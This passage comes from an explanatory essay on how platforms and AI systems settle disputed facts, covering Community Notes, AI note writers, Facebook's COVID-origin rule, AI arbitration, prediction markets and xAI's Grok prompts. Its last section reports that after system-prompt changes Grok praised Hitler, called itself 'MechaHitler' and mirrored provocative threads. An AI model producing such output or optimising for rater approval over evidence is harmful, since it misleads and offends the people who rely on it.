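The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte likens the effect to adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. Note B's score falls to about 0.46 with its 100 ratings and would be about 0.35 with 20, which is too low for publication. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte found that a third of the waiting notes that met the algorithm's other main conditions would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had.

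Other users dispute misleading posts on X much sooner than Community Notes appear. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, examined 1,841 misleading posts. The first comment disputing the post with a reason or evidence came after a median of six minutes, and the first note came after 9.7 hours. The study counted attempted corrections whether or not they were right, while notes are checked before they appear, and that check accounts for part of the delay.

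Agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence than a majority by Goldman's test, because a rater who dislikes a note's politics would be less likely to approve it if it were false. Such raters can still agree on a false note. A correct note on a bitterly divided subject may also never reach the threshold, and the Columbia Journalism Review reports that divisive falsehoods have gone unchecked for this reason. It also found users organising on Telegram to get published notes hidden again.

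A false note can pass if both camps trust the same source. On the morning after the fire, left and right would both have approved a note that gave the death toll as 12 and linked to the news agency. The algorithm also measures only one kind of disagreement. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, X limits $f_u$ to a single number to avoid overfitting sparse data. Raters who disagree about American politics may still share a nationality, a religion or an investment, and the algorithm would treat their agreement on those subjects as agreement between opposing sides.

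A 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines rated 97% of them entirely accurate. There is a great deal of good published research on vaccines, so the figure may not carry over to notes on a shooting or a war.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run programs that propose notes, though human raters still decide which notes appear. In the best independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own note-writing program on X from November 2025 to January 2026. An xAI model searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini decided whether a note was worth writing and drafted it. The system declined 29% of the posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts.

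| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Favourable ratings that praised the sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unfavourable ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Unfavourable ratings that called the note incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The AI notes look worse in the second row, but timing put them at a disadvantage. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first about two thirds of the time. Later notes collect fewer ratings, which lowers the score the algorithm gives them.

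Li and Bakker first compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The difference was nearly the same for left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 for right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still had a small advantage, scoring 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, 16% favoured the AI note and 13% favoured the human one.

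Raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether it is accurate. The reasons they tick suggest that they preferred the AI notes for their sources and neutral tone. The two kinds of note do not differ significantly in the last row, which comes closest to a judgement about facts. Raters also found AI notes unnecessary more often, typically because the system had corrected a joke.

AI notes cited Reuters more often than human notes did (7.7% against 1.6%), and the outlets they cited had better reliability ratings. Citing well-rated outlets usually helps, but the forty newspapers that reprinted the wire story would have had good ratings too. Human writers linked far more often to posts on X, which can be rumours or eyewitness accounts. Of the human notes, 2.6% linked to Grok. When one of those notes agrees with a reply from Grok, a reader may count them as two independent checks, although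 both rely on Grok.

In the autumn of 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the Community Notes that the public saw on X each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who built the system, describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system now belongs to SpaceXAI.

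The writer first estimates which posts are likely to end up with a published note. Two versions of Grok, one specially trained on what raters have found helpful in the past, then research the post and draft notes. Several filters discard drafts that raters would probably dislike. One compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Another checks screenshots of the cited pages, so a note claiming that a picture is old must link to a page that contains the same picture. After publication, another model monitors the note's ratings and can withdraw it after as few as three.

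Only the screenshot filter clearly compares the note with the evidence. The rest of the system is mostly trained to get approval from a politically mixed group of raters, so it has the same limit as the human feedback described earlier. If the raters have read only the reprints, a note with the wrong death toll will do well at every stage.

A clear benefit is that more notes get published. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers raised the number by 86% in a year, and that X's writer used only 22% of the raters' effort to produce its half. Among posts with a published note, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but people may also be giving up writing notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou in which requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok arrived, compared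 with the earlier trend. This comparison cannot rule out other causes. Losing human writers would be harmful, though, because 30% of the posts with a published note had attracted notes only from people.

The clearest evidence of what people add comes from notes that Grok drafts and contributors then correct. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 2026. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or supplied missing context, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether the post needed a note. Scores rose most when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. But fewer of these notes reached the public than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them.

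### Facebook's rule on the origin of COVID-19

A wrong note leaves the post in place for readers to judge. Moderation can remove it, so a mistake about the facts costs more.

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization, Facebook began to remove claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May, citing continuing investigations and the advice of health experts. The rule had enforced a real consensus among scientists. In March 2020 five scientists had argued in *Nature Medicine*, from the virus's genome, that it was not constructed in a laboratory. A month earlier, 27 scientists had signed a letter in *The Lancet* condemning claims of an unnatural origin as conspiracy theories. But the signatories had not each investigated the virus's origin independently. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, led a charity that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute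 of Virology, and in June 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller statement of his interests.

No decisive evidence appeared between February and May. In March, a joint WHO-China study called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", though WHO's director-general said the idea needed more investigation. In mid-May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained viable. On the day Facebook dropped the rule, President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to look again. The rule had rested on visible agreement among experts, which had broken down by then.

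Part of the trouble was the word "man-made", which properly describes an engineered virus. A laboratory can also leak a natural virus it has collected, and the evidence on a leak differs from the evidence on engineering. By 2023 almost all US intelligence agencies had concluded that the COVID-19 virus was not genetically engineered, so the claim Facebook removed, that the virus was man-made, may well be false.

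The question of a laboratory leak is more open. Those who favour a natural origin point out that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan, and that swabs from the part of the market selling live animals contained the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Those who favour a leak reply that investigators may have looked for cases mainly near the market, and that nobody had found an infected animal there. They also note that the outbreak began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, and that in 2018 the laboratory's American partners had proposed giving bat viruses a feature that the pandemic virus also has. But no public record shows that the laboratory held the virus or a close enough ancestor before the outbreak.

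In 2025, expert bodies still disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In January the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. In June a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the data the group had requested.

In the IPCC's terms, Facebook treated high agreement as if it were robust evidence. Its rule may have been wrong even if the virus had a natural origin, because the evidence in February 2021 did not justify removing the other view. Such a rule also damages the record that later judgements rely on. If a platform deletes every post on one side, the remaining posts will agree whether or not they are right, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. A model trained on them would learn the consensus but not how it came about.

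### Error rates in moderation

Platforms publish little about how often models misjudge factual claims, so most of the evidence comes from tests by outsiders. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models did much better with a curated database of evidence. Such a database is useful for claims that somebody has already checked, but if it contains the fact-checkers' own findings, a good score mainly shows that the model can look them up. Most of the claims were older than the test, and the researchers warn that breaking news could be harder to check.

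Perplexity's model failed to support about one in five of Grok's "false" verdicts that it could assess. If X had removed every post that Grok called false, a policy based on the second model's verdicts would have left roughly a fifth of them up. Either model could have been wrong where they disagreed.

Even if a model's error rate in fact-checking were known, it would not apply to moderation, because the posts are different. Suppose a model catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones.

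| | Posts that users doubt | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| False posts per 1,000 | 500 | 20 |
| False posts flagged | 450 | 18 |
| True posts flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 5% | 73% |

The first column uses Grok's finding that about half of the posts people ask about are false, and the 2% in the second is an assumption. The same model looks reliable when it answers questions but would do serious harm if it removed posts on its own. Its flags would be better used to choose which posts a person reviews.

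### Arbitration and prediction markets

An arbitrator settles a dispute between two parties, and the decision normally binds them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The parties submit their evidence and confirm that the system has summarised their claims correctly. The system then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the award.

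Because the system considers only what the parties submit, it avoids some of the errors that mislead chatbots. For example, forty newspaper reports about a collapsed wall do not count unless one side submits them, and the other side can then show that they all copied one press release. The association developed the system with more than 1,500 past construction awards, so any consensus in how earlier arbitrators reasoned still influences it. That is less worrying than a consensus about the facts of the case, since parties usually want similar cases to be decided similarly.

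In April 2025 a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He alleged that the arbitrator had used AI to write it and that it relied on facts neither side had presented. He also cited a ChatGPT response that described one passage as looking machine-written. That is very weak evidence, because chatbots are bad at identifying who wrote a text. The complaint about outside facts is stronger, because the parties can check it against the record. It would matter just as much if a person had found those facts through an ordinary search.

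Prediction markets face the opposite problem, because their rules often require whoever settles them to rely on press reports. People bet on events in these markets, and someone has to declare the result before the winners are paid. Polymarket, one of the largest, refers disputed questions to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. UMA's developers have tested an AI agent that researches questions and recommends answers, but people decided the disputes described below. Many contracts name "a consensus of credible reporting" as the test, so a model that applied the rule literally would report the corpus consensus by design.

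Polymarket's contract on the Venezuelan election of July 2024 listed official information as its main source, but a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed a large victory for Edmundo González, and much of the foreign press found them convincing. The token holders settled the market for González, and people who had bet on Maduro protested that the official result was clear.

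Both sides could quote the contract, so a model's answer would have depended on which clause it gave priority. The council was best placed to know the result, as the coroner was for the fire, but it had a motive to misreport it and withheld the figures that would have let others check. The tally sheets were better evidence than either the council's announcement or the number of newspapers that doubted it.

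Another contract was a bet on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which some outlets called a suit and others did not, and the token holders settled on "no". The dispute was largely about how people use the word "suit", so a count of texts was relevant evidence. The question was still a bad basis for large bets, because usage was divided and the contract did not specify what majority was needed.

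### Telling Grok to distrust the media

A developer could respond to the risk that the whole press is wrong by telling a model to distrust it. xAI tried something close to this with its model Grok. PolitiFact recounts that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Between 4 and 7 July 2025, xAI added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every question, telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Fortune, 2025). The prompt also included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

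Grok's answers soon moved to the right, and Fortune quotes one that referred to "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for government. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. Willison (2025) quotes the lines that xAI, after testing them separately, identified as the cause. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and language of the post being answered. The line about media bias was not among those quoted.

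If xAI's account is right, the second of those lines is the more instructive, because a model that mirrors the post it is replying to is still following a consensus. It follows the consensus of a single thread instead of that of the press, and the thread may consist of a few people trying to provoke it.

xAI repeatedly changed Grok's instructions. According to a New York Times analysis summarised by The Decoder, it told Grok on 11 July not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and restored an earlier prompt four days later. On 8 July Grok had answered that there were potentially infinite genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Such changes show that one sentence in a prompt can shift a model's answers within days, but not whether the answers became more accurate, because the examples mostly concern politics and values.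 Grok had also received a milder warning about mainstream authority and media two months earlier, so its answers before 11 July are not a clean baseline.

The fire example shows why general distrust is a poor remedy. The wire story and the coroner together gave odds of about 10 to 1 that 9 people died. If a model halves the weight of all evidence by taking the square root of each likelihood ratio, the odds fall to about 3 to 1, so the model is less sure but gives the same answer. To change its answer, a model has to distrust some sources more than others, and this helps only if it distrusts the right ones.

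An instruction to distrust the media can easily lead a model to discount accurate sources. Most people would learn of the coroner's finding from a newspaper. On the night of the Bondi attack, a television network had named the right man while posts on X were spreading a false name from a fake site, so a model that discounted the network and trusted the posts would have named the wrong man. Read strictly, xAI's instruction applied only to "subjective viewpoints", not to facts such as a name or a death toll, but nobody has shown that Grok kept to that distinction.

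A later version of the prompt, which The Decoder reproduces, instructed Grok to assume bias in the viewpoints of X users as well, and to search for sources that represent all parties to a controversy. This is fairer and makes Grok more likely to find a minority report, but it still sorts sources by side. The coroner and the news agency were not on different sides, so balancing the parties would not have shown Grok that only the coroner had examined the bodies.
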